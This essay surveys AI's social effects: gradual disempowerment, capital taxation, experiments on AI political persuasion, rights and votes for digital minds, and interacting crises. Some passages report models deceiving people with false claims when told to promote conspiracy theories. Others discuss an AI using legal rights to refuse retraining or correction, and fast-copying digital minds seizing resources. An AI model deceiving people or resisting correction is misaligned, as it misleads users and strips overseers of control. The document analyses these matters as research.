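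Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated or even unnoticed assumptions. One important assumption is that today's property rights survive. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* is more hopeful about people who make things for other people, though its author, who writes for a living, admits this might be wishful thinking. If the rich want human musicians and waiters however good the robots are, they will spend some of their income on workers, and how much will depend on their tastes.

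Forethought's *Will Automation Cause Runaway Inequality?* (2026) is an interview with Trammell himself, so it doesn't settle the dispute, but it usefully discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself. One could track, for example, how much human labour goes into making a robot and its parts. As long as that amount remains large, the old correction still works.

### Gradual disempowerment

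Even people with a comfortable income could lose their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to keep them running. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because these systems have always needed people.

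Firms that let AI pick suppliers in seconds will take customers from firms whose managers approve every order, so owners will hand more decisions to AI to keep up. Students will stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which will make those jobs easier to automate. Household spending is now about 70% of US output, largely because people earn wages. As labour's share of income falls, businesses will have more reason to sell to each other and less to sell to households. In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, automated firms outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable.

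**The state.** Governments have depended on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a selfish government would fund a school programme that costs $10 billion if it eventually raised wages enough to bring in $15 billion in tax. If machines did most of the work and the programme brought in only $300 million, the government would lose money on it and would need some other reason to care about the children. It could also ignore a strike, because its revenue would come from data centres that kept running.

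Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on oil money and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing the public. The comparison is suggestive, but oil doesn't always weaken democracy. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and remains one. But the Norwegian state still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state can do without them.

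**Culture.** Customs and ideologies have depended on people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea can spread without doing people any good. One example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data. Although nobody had chosen to preserve the character, later models from other companies could then take it on after a few lines of prompting.

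Changes in one system also spread to the others. Companies can use AI profits to lobby for weaker rules and to advertise a way of life that suits their interests. Using one system to correct another can backfire. If the state taxes AI firms and gives everyone an income, people come to rely on the state instead of employers, at the same time as the state stops needing them.

All of this could happen with everyone following ordinary incentives, without a disobedient AI or a plot. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction. This is the least convincing part of their argument, and much weaker than their case that people would lose their say. In an economy a hundred times larger than today's, feeding everyone would take a tiny share of output, so even a slight remaining concern for people would be enough to keep them fed.

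### Votes, ownership and AI representatives

People who do no paid work can have considerable political power. Pensioners contribute little labour, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of labour's economic power. They also think redistribution would become easier in one way, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work with high pay. Votes still matter. In 2026, discontent over living costs helped the Democrats win the US midterm elections.

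Pensioners receive an income without working, but workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one, and pensioners' children and grandchildren still do jobs the state needs. If nobody's labour mattered, people's votes would have to protect them without that support. Trammell and Patel suggest that people might instead keep some power through their ability to cause damage, but this ability would also give governments a reason to watch everyone closely.

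Ownership gives people another source of influence. If AI systems obey the owners of firms and most citizens are owners, the economy still serves human wishes, however little people work. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning from Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats mostly stayed rich, however, so they lost influence rather than income.

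The most promising reply is that aligned AI could represent people as well as replace them. A citizen's own AI could read every bill, vote the citizen's shares and notice when a company was quietly shifting costs onto the public. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their proposed remedies, though they doubt that aligning individual AI systems is enough. Even if each system does what its owner asks, competition between the owners can produce an outcome none of them wanted. Delegates could help with that by negotiating agreements that bind all the competitors. But they would have little leverage when negotiating for people the other side doesn't need, and the rich might have better delegates. Delegates would help people use the votes and property they already have, but would do much less for people who had neither.

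*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' for combining uninterrupted AI progress with a steady loss of human influence. Societies may not stay calm while this happens. Strikes or a change of government could interrupt the process while people still had some leverage, although a violent interruption could also give rulers an excuse to take more power.

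### Remedies for income and for power

Raising the money to support workers may be easier than making sure the payments continue once the workers have nothing to bargain with. In the last row of the worked example, a 2% tax on the computers' income would raise $9.9 million, or $99,000 for each of the 100 workers. This would almost triple the workers' incomes and leave the owners with 98% of the computers' income.

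| Remedy | Effect on income | Effect on bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance and training | Softens losses while other jobs exist | Keeps people in jobs that employers need, for a time |
| Reserving some jobs for people | Can keep wages rising, at a growing cost in output | Strong where people can refuse an order, as judges can |
| Universal income paid from taxes | Can be generous | Weak, because a government can cut it |
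| Shares that individuals own | Rises with the economy | Gives people votes in companies, unless they sell |
| Public ownership of computing power | Rises with the economy | Depends on whether voters control the officials who run it |
| AI representatives | None directly | Helps people use the rights they have |

Wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay someone loses by having to take a worse-paid job, suits the near future. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that governments test it along with applied training, because the outlook for jobs is uncertain. Neither would help much if there were no better job to train for. Reserving jobs for people could work for longer. Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough jobs would keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. But a country that reserved many jobs might fall behind one that didn't.

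Universal income is simple, but politicians can cut it. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 its governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court allowed it. Alaskans still had jobs and votes. People who lived entirely on such a payment would lose more from a cut and, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, be less able to resist it.

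Shares are harder to take away than a payment, because a government would have to seize property. But people can sell them. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a few buyers built up enormous holdings. A share that people couldn't sell, and that paid a dividend for life, would avoid this. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource like land and distributing the returns. This could pay for the same dividend, but whoever ran the state would control the most important machines in the economy. Individual shares preserve more bargaining power because they leave decisions to many people.

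Most of these remedies need a tax on capital, which is hard to time. Albrecht argues that such a tax hurts workers as long as they still need machines to be productive, because it discourages investment and so lowers wages. Korinek and Suh's model supports this for the period when labour is scarce. After full automation, wages no longer depend on how many machines there are, so the tax would not lower them. Waiting until then is better economically, but workers would have lost the leverage to demand the tax. A government could pass the law early and let the rate rise automatically as labour's share of income fell. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) takes a similarly conditional approach to the US budget, working through scenarios with different combinations of growth, inequality, job losses and capital's share of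 income.

Capital can also move abroad. Trammell and Patel consider two countries with equal amounts of capital. If one raises its tax on capital, investors put all their new money into the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year. Investors could build automated factories almost anywhere taxes were lowest, because the factories wouldn't need local workers. Governments would therefore have to agree on a minimum tax rate, but a country growing fast enough on capital from the others might not need their goodwill and could refuse.

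## Public judgement and the status of digital minds

People who lose the bargaining power that comes from work will depend more on their votes. Votes protect them only if they can judge what they hear, and every election needs settled rules on who can vote. AI could make it harder to know whom to believe, and could also lead people to ask whether some software deserves protection, property or a vote.

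### How persuasive AI is

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of "super-persuasion", in which anyone could have the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers arguing for any falsehood. Researchers have since measured how much current AI can change people's minds.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about political issues and rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The conversations covered 707 issues. On average, a conversation moved people about 9 points towards the AI's side, compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them about 16 points.

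Giving the models personal details added less than one point, although many people fear that AI will exploit such information. Larger models were more persuasive, but only by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. If that trend continued, 10,000 times as much computation would add about six points, which is far too little to control what people believe. Training a model specifically to persuade made one small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so people with few resources could use this method too.

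*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and skilled people changed opinions in 18,978 text conversations. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. It remained more persuasive after the debaters spent eight hours practising against it and studying what it would have said in their place. They drew level only when the researchers made the AI's replies as short and slow as theirs. Normally the AI wrote 294 words almost at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

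When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid, and typically talked for 14 minutes. If a campaign could get only one voter in 20 to do the same, the lasting change in average opinion would be about a tenth of a point. The company behind a popular assistant has a much better opportunity to shift opinion, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. Nobody has measured how years of slightly slanted conversations would affect opinion.

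A campaign may be able to get people to act without changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a short conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause, and the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. But signing a petition takes little effort, so this is weak evidence that AI could get people to do something more demanding, such as join a strike.

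### Correction and manipulation

The same ability can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A fall of that size would take someone from 80% sure to 64% sure, so many participants presumably still believed the theory, but less firmly.

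In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether AI could push belief in the other direction. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, nearly always a false one, and told the AI to argue for or against it. The table shows how belief changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
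|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Most of these models could mislead people about as well as they could inform them. The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory the researchers told it to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

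Both correction and manipulation seem to work by supplying many apparent facts, which people can't check while they are talking. In the debating study, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. But lying isn't essential, since Gemini made far more false claims than Claude and persuaded fewer people, and GPT-4o still raised belief a little when it had to be accurate. It could do this by presenting true facts selectively. For example, an AI could truthfully describe secret government experiments and leave out that nobody has found mind-altering chemicals in aircraft trails.

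Instructing the model to be accurate reduced its ability to mislead people by about two thirds but barely reduced its ability to correct false beliefs. A second conversation, in which the model admitted the deception and rebutted its own false claims, also reduced belief to below its initial level. But in the experiment this conversation immediately followed the first, and a real manipulator wouldn't arrange one.

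### When distrust is reasonable

People might respond to persuasive AI by ignoring arguments altogether. Suppose that skilled people can make a convincing case for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Someone who starts out 50% confident in a claim and hears a convincing case for it should become 80% confident. If AI can make an equally convincing case for 95% of claims, true or false, then hearing one is no evidence, and the listener should stay at 50%. Ignoring arguments is then sensible, but it also prevents people from learning true things from them.

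The solution is to judge the source as well as the argument. If a model argues well for true claims and badly for false ones, a convincing case from it is evidence again. But people need to know which models do this, and they are bad at telling. In the debating study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that it had made things up.

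MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve public reasoning overall, partly because customers will prefer honest models. The conspiracy experiments give this mixed support. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose more among people whom the AI had misled than among those it had corrected. Across all four experiments, though, participants rated the AI that argued against the conspiracy theory somewhat more highly than the one that argued for it. People who trusted AI more at the start changed their beliefs more, whichever side the AI argued.

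*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a simple warning cut AI's effect on political opinions by about half, without a significant fall in general trust in AI. The warning, given to some of the 3,208 American participants, said that developers or users can instruct AI to persuade and that AI may present only one side. Every participant talked to an AI that was trying to persuade them, so the experiments can't show whether the warning made people more discerning or whether it would have halved the effect of an honest AI as well.

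An AI adviser could earn trust through a record of forecasts that people later check. This works well for predicting inflation or election results, but less well for judging whether a constitution is fair, because nobody can check the answer, and an adviser with a hidden bias could still be accurate on everything people can check.

### Discoveries nobody wants

Even excellent evidence can fail to change what people do. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths among the mothers fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many leading doctors still rejected his conclusion. He couldn't explain why washing worked, and accepting his conclusion meant admitting that they had been infecting their patients.

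A discovery by AI could be harder to accept than one by humans, because the reasoning might be too long for anyone to follow and people would have to take part of it on trust. They would also have reason to be suspicious if the discovery benefited the AI. If an AI system concluded that AI workers suffer, companies that depended on those workers would have a strong motive to dismiss the finding. But an AI that wanted better treatment would have a motive to argue for the finding whether or not it was true, and could probably argue better than any human advocate.

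### Why there is no test

Digital minds are AI systems or simulated people that may have experiences or interests that matter morally. Doctors judge a patient's pain mainly from what the patient says and does, and can assume that the patient's brain works much like their own. Neither method works well for AI. A chatbot has learned from vast amounts of human writing, so it can describe pain convincingly without feeling any.

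Researchers could look inside the system instead, but what they should look for depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to a central workspace that shares information with many specialised processes, and a computer program could have such a workspace. Integrated information theory ties it to how strongly a system's physical parts affect each other, and its supporters argue that this integration is almost absent in ordinary computer chips, whatever program they run. The same AI could therefore be conscious under one theory and not the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention the possibility that consciousness is a confused concept. Biologists explained how living things work without finding a single essence of life, and researchers might similarly explain minds without finding a single essence of consciousness.

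The stakes are high even if AI consciousness is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a certain design can suffer, and companies run ten billion copies of it. Because the copies are alike, either all of them can suffer or none can. There is then a 1% chance of a moral disaster affecting more beings than there are humans, and a 99% chance that any money spent on protecting the copies is wasted.

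### Reasons to fake feelings and to deny them

Companies can make money from AI that seems to have feelings. A customer may want a companion who misses them, or a faithful imitation of a dead parent. Other companies don't want customers to worry about the welfare of their accounting software, so they have a reason to train it to deny having feelings or to say that it enjoys serving people. These statements are not good evidence of whether an AI has feelings, since the company would want it to make them whether or not they were true.

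In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 52 experts estimated what share of digital minds would systematically and falsely deny having experiences. The median answer was 11.5%, and the average was 23% because some experts gave much higher figures. These are guesses about beings that may never exist. If there were a billion digital minds, the median estimate would mean that 115 million of them had experiences but denied having them.

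Owners could also shape what an AI wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to factory-farmed chickens, which farmers have bred to grow about four times as fast as in the 1950s. A company might be able to design an AI that approves of how it is treated, which farmers can't do with chickens. It's unclear whether the AI's approval would make its treatment acceptable or would itself be part of the wrong done to it.

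### Protection and property

Welfare protections would require the least of society. A law could ban torturing digital minds or let them choose to be switched off. Some protections are easy enough to adopt without knowing whether AI can feel anything. In 2025 Anthropic gave some of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution. Other protections could be very burdensome, such as a ban on creating certain kinds of mind. Rules written for animals may also fit digital minds badly. For example, it is unclear whether a company that deletes a running copy but keeps a saved version with all its memories has killed the mind or only paused it.

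Economic rights would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Goldstein and Salib argue for such rights in a paper that Salib discusses in Filan's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). They reason that an AI that owns nothing, and whose owner may delete it at any time, has little to gain from keeping a bargain with people. If courts would enforce its contracts and protect its earnings, it could do better by trading with people than by fighting them. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Whether economic rights would make AI safer in practice is disputed, since they would also give AI systems resources of their own.

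Those resources could grow quickly. Unlike a human worker, an AI could use its wages to rent computers and run more copies of itself, each of which would earn wages too. If the AI does whatever its owner says, the owner effectively controls its property.

Political rights raise the hardest problems. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imaginary AI whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. She lives under laws she has no say in, and can't vote, own property or sign a contract. Her makers also prevent her from developing political opinions, because these might annoy some users. Most people would consider it a grave injustice to treat a human adult this way.

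### One instance, one vote

Copying makes it hard to give digital beings the vote fairly. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if each AI instance had one vote, the digital beings that copied themselves fastest would gain most of the political power.

Suppose a country has 200 million human voters and a company runs one million copies of Emma. If the number of copies doubles every month, there will be 256 million after eight months, enough to outvote the humans. If the copies were obedient, the company would decide how they voted. It could also run 201 million copies for only the hour it takes to vote. At a dollar per copy per hour, that majority would cost about $200 million, less than the billions that campaigns and their supporters spent on the 2024 US presidential election.

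Democracies haven't needed a rule against creating new voters to win elections because people can't reproduce as fast as AI can be copied. A child takes 18 years to reach voting age, costs a lot to raise and often disagrees with its parents. Alternatives to giving every AI copy a vote would remove some of the advantage of copying, but each has drawbacks.

| Rule | What an owner gains by copying | Who might have a complaint |
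|---|---|---|
| One vote per instance | As many votes as it can afford | Human voters |
| One vote shared by all copies of a model | Nothing, unless small changes count as a new model | Copies that have lived apart for years and now disagree |
| A vote after 18 years | Nothing at first, then a vote for every copy it kept | AI adults who wait as long as children |
| A fixed tenth of the seats for all AI | Control of those seats at most | AI citizens, if they far outnumber people |
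| No votes | Nothing | Anyone like Emma |

A limit on how many voting minds anyone may create would deal with the problem more directly. To enforce it, the government would have to know what was running on every large computer, including computers abroad if copies running there could vote.

Wrongly granting votes to digital minds and wrongly withholding them could both be hard to reverse. A majority of fast-copying voters would be unlikely to vote itself out of power. A later parliament could grant votes that had been withheld, but the people who benefit from digital minds' work would have little reason to correct the mistake, and billions of beings might suffer during the delay. That makes early welfare protections more important, and perhaps also an official who can speak for digital minds in parliament or in court, as guardians do for children.

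### The case against rights for AI

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI experts at the Vatican that "machines are tools, not persons". According to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*, he said AI systems have no bodies or experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. He also warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity".

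His claim about experience may be right, and philosophers who think consciousness requires a living body would agree with it. But nobody can currently show that it is true of every AI people might build.

The warning about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim. Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons* connects it to the case of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot. If the law treated a chatbot as a person, the company that made it could blame the chatbot, and a family like hers might have no one to hold accountable. Companies already use subsidiaries with few assets to limit what they can lose in court, and an AI with no money could serve the same purpose.

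This is a strong objection to letting AI take over its maker's legal liability, but a much weaker one to welfare protections. The law forbids cruelty to dogs, and owners still have to pay when their dogs bite someone. A country could protect AI systems from cruelty in the same way and keep their makers fully liable. It could even let AI systems own property, as long as their makers had to cover any damages the systems couldn't pay.

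The Hindustan Times opinion article *AI Is a Tool, Not a Soul* makes a broader objection. The United States declared independence on the premise that people receive their rights from their Creator, and the article argues that granting rights on any other basis would contradict it. The argument will persuade people who ground human rights in religion, but those who ground them in the ability to suffer or to reason could accept rights for a conscious AI without giving up any of their own rights.

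Voters are likely to be divided as well. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* also estimated public opinion ten years after the first digital mind. Their median estimates were that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds exist, 50% would support basic protection from harm, and 30% would support civil rights beyond that. They gave a 37.5% chance that the issue would become one of the five most contentious in American politics. Voters would form these opinions partly in conversation with AI, and its makers, and perhaps the AI itself, would have an interest in what voters conclude.

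## What changes when the problems arrive together

In the same year, a country might face a wave of cyberattacks, a collapse in wages and a dispute over voting rights for AI. Problems that arrive together add to the backlog of decisions at slow institutions. They can also require the same officials and money, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Some may share a cause, which can be good or bad.

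### Ten challenges

Suppose a society faces ten challenges and has a 90% chance of handling each one well. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it handles all ten well is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the challenges arrive together, and having less time and money for each lowers each chance to 80%, the chance of handling all ten well falls to 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Now suppose the outcomes all depend on one factor, such as whether governments get sound advice from AI. If there is a 90% chance that the advice is sound, and sound advice is enough to handle all ten problems, the chance of handling all ten is 90%.

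| Situation | All ten handled well | Five or more handled badly |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 90% each | 35% | 0.2% |
| Independent, 80% each because of crowding | 11% | 3.3% |
| One common factor, 90% | 90% | 10% |

Correlation puts all the failures in the same unlucky outcome without changing their average rate, which is one in ten in both of the 90% cases. This helps if a single failure, such as a permanent dictatorship, would ruin the future, but hurts if society could recover from one or two failures and not from five.

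*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* traces the challenges to a common cause, AI that speeds up research, but society could still handle some well and others badly. For example, arms talks could collapse while drug regulators do well. The people in charge are more likely to affect all the outcomes together, and MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend making sure that the politicians and AI executives with the most power over superintelligence are responsible, competent and accountable. In the example, completely solving one of ten independent challenges raises the chance of ten successes only from 35% to 39%. If a single factor decides all ten, improving its chance of going well from 90% to 95% raises the chance of ten successes by five points and halves the chance that all ten fail.

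### Polycrisis

Researchers who study how crises interact often use the word "polycrisis", which Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined in the 1990s. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) write that a crisis occurs when a sudden trigger hits a system that slow-moving stresses have already weakened. They identify three ways crises in different systems can become linked.

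The same stress can harm several systems, as when automation reduces both household incomes and tax revenue. One crisis can also cause another. An engineered virus might lead a government to take emergency powers, which a president then uses to cancel an election. Or two crises can make each other worse. If people distrust health officials, they may ignore advice in a pandemic, and the resulting deaths may make them trust officials even less.

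Critics object that the word "polycrisis" can substitute for explanation. The political economist Andreas Bieler argues that some crises are only symptoms of deeper structural ones (Bieler 2026, in *Dissecting the Polycrisis, Charting the Conceptual Terrain of Enquiry*). *The Mirage of Polycrisis* criticises the concept from the left for replacing structural explanations with a profusion of data. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2026) reports that researchers who favour the concept also warn that casual use could make it a "catch-all cliché".

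In *More than a buzzword?*, Delannoy, Leveugle and colleagues (2025) asked fifty experts to sort statements about polycrisis. All agreed that it spills across sectors and borders, but they disagreed about what drives it. Their agreement is weak evidence for the concept, since people who think a concept is empty seldom become experts on it. Bieler's distinction is useful whatever one thinks of his politics. If falling wages, lost bargaining power and neglected voters all result from machines replacing workers, a government that treats them as three separate crises may spend its effort on symptoms.

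### Tightly coupled systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small faults are bound to combine into serious accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways that operators don't expect. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly forces the next, so there is little slack and no time to work out what is wrong. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait a few days.

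The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant combined several faults that were each manageable on their own. The main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and valves left closed by mistake blocked the backup supply. A relief valve then opened and stuck, but a control panel light made it look shut. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

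Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central control so that everyone responds at once. A society with many fast-moving problems would need both, even though they conflict.

Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled but have very few accidents, because their staff train constantly and report small errors. This is a good objection to the claim that accidents are inevitable. But those staff became reliable through years of practice with much the same equipment, and in a decade of very rapid change they would keep getting new equipment.

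### The outages of November 2026

A run of technology failures in November 2026 is a small real example of problems arriving together. In less than a week, outages hit United Airlines, Apple, the Marriott hotel chain, Microsoft's email and office software, payments at JPMorgan Chase, and an internal network at the US National Security Agency. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) cites one researcher's analysis that this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013.

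The most disruptive failure was at the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control. On 13 November, work on a router at one site in Arkansas made 17 of the country's 22 en-route control centres unstable, as Rice reports in *Analysts Call For Investigation, Audit On US Nationwide Outages*. The agency stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled over 12,000 flights. This was the tight coupling Perrow described, but the agency could keep aircraft on the ground while engineers fixed the network. Governments have no comparable way to halt every new technology while they catch up.

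AI had a clearer part in the NSA's outage. It had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart after urgent repairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

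Technical staff now have many more flaws to repair. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November security release addressed 1,235, compared with 63 a year earlier. The article argues that the same teams also have to finish older projects and deliver new AI ones. A security manager, a product manager and a chief executive may each set a reasonable deadline without checking whether one team can meet all three. With less time for testing, engineers are more likely to install a repair that breaks something. The author has no inside knowledge of the outages and offers this only as a likely contributor to some of them.

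Nobody has found a common cause. Microsoft blamed a software defect combined with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity, and said AI was not responsible. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and the aviation agency's trouble began while a contractor was replacing copper cables. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained to ABC News that no one had fully explained the failures (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). Some of the clustering may be coincidence. But if Clayton is right, at least one failure came from the rush to fix flaws that AI had helped find.

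### Paying for several remedies

Competition for money can change which problems are worth solving. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that when there are several large catastrophes, the value of averting one depends on what happens with the others, so the usual rule of averting a catastrophe if the benefit exceeds the cost can fail.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society averts them. Consumption today is 1, and welfare is

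V = −(1/C₀ + 1/C₁)

where C₀ is consumption today and C₁ is consumption in the future. In this formula, losing a unit of consumption hurts more when people are poorer. If only one catastrophe threatened, society would give up at most 33% of its consumption, now and later, to avert it. With a second one looming, it would pay up to 40% to avert the first, because people would otherwise be poorer in the future and each remaining unit would matter more. But it would pay only 60% to avert both, not 80%, since the first sacrifice makes any further sacrifice more painful.

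Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each looks worthwhile on its own, because the benefit is 40%.

| Choice | Consumption today | Future consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to avert exactly one, because averting the other would then be worth at most 33% of what remains and cost 35%. A government also can't always start with the most serious catastrophe and work down the list. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, with three catastrophes, averting the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, but society does best by averting the other two.

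These results matter only when the costs are large. If each remedy cost 5% of consumption, society should avert both, as the usual rule implies. Air filters and better disease monitoring would cost far less than that, and an industrial explosion would make money even less scarce. A head of government's time fits the example better, because one crisis can easily take up a third of it. Researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, say that governments concentrate on visible shocks and overlook slow changes. If that pattern holds, a cabinet would respond to a drone attack long before it noticed people gradually losing influence.

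Some safeguards cost less per risk when several risks arise at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that monitoring sewage for new viruses protects against ten dangerous experiments about as easily as against one. Protective equipment doesn't offer this saving, because each laboratory needs its own.

### Remedies that conflict

Some remedies would work against each other even if a government had unlimited money. For example, merging rival AI companies into a single project would ease the pressure to race. When two companies are a month apart, neither can spend six months on safety tests without falling behind, but a merged project with no close rival could. But if the project's managers tried to take power, no competitor would have comparable AI to expose or resist them. Directors from several countries and independent auditors would reduce this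 danger, but they could slow the project down and let an outside rival catch up.

Rights for AI systems raise a similar conflict. Goldstein and Salib argue that economic rights might make AI systems less inclined to fight people, but some other rights could obstruct safety work. Safety researchers currently test models in fake situations, read their reasoning, retrain them and shut them down. If the law gave an AI privacy or a right to refuse retraining, a dangerous system could use those rights to avoid correction. A right to keep its earnings would interfere much less with these methods.

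Surveillance can prevent terrorism and also help a dictator. Suppose that a monitoring system cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 0.2%, but raises the yearly chance of a lasting dictatorship from 0.2% to 1.2%. The total risk rises from 1.2% to 1.4%, although the agency responsible for preventing attacks would consider the system a great success. These figures are invented, and better ones might favour the system, but judging it requires estimating both risks.

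Giving every agency an aligned AI adviser might not help, since each adviser might recommend whatever was best for its own agency. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) expects interactions like these, as well as individual misaligned systems, to become a major source of harm.

Conflicts like these are easier to manage when the problems come one at a time, because a remedy can be temporary. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards at the start of the Second World War and abolished them in 1952. If the threats of terrorism and a coup last through the same ten years, there is no safe time to remove the surveillance.

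*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes an extreme version of the conflict. It assumes that superintelligent systems are fairly friendly and that defences mostly work, but still predicts that the digital minds that copy themselves and seize resources fastest will eventually crowd people out. Preventing this would take a safeguard strong enough to stop every such outbreak for as long as civilisation lasts, which the essay acknowledges would mean an extreme degree of control. One reader replied that somebody who saw the first steam engines in 1712 couldn't have foreseen all their consequences, and that trying to plan so far ahead may make things worse. That is a strong reason not to rush to build a permanent safeguard, but a weaker reason to avoid limited ones that people could later remove.

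### Could speed lower the total risk?

Slowing down would give people more time for each problem, but could also leave them in danger for longer. Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk comes from being in a dangerous situation, such as a nuclear standoff, and grows the longer the situation lasts. Transition risk comes from taking a step, such as switching on a new kind of machine, and doesn't depend on how long people wait before taking it.

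Suppose a dangerous stretch of technology carries a state risk of 0.2% a year. If society takes 50 years to pass through it, the yearly risks add up to 10%. If society moves ten times faster, it takes five years and the risks add up to 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner base their main argument for faster progress on this effect. They also argue that stopping would not avoid the danger, because even a small yearly risk adds up to near certainty over a long enough time.

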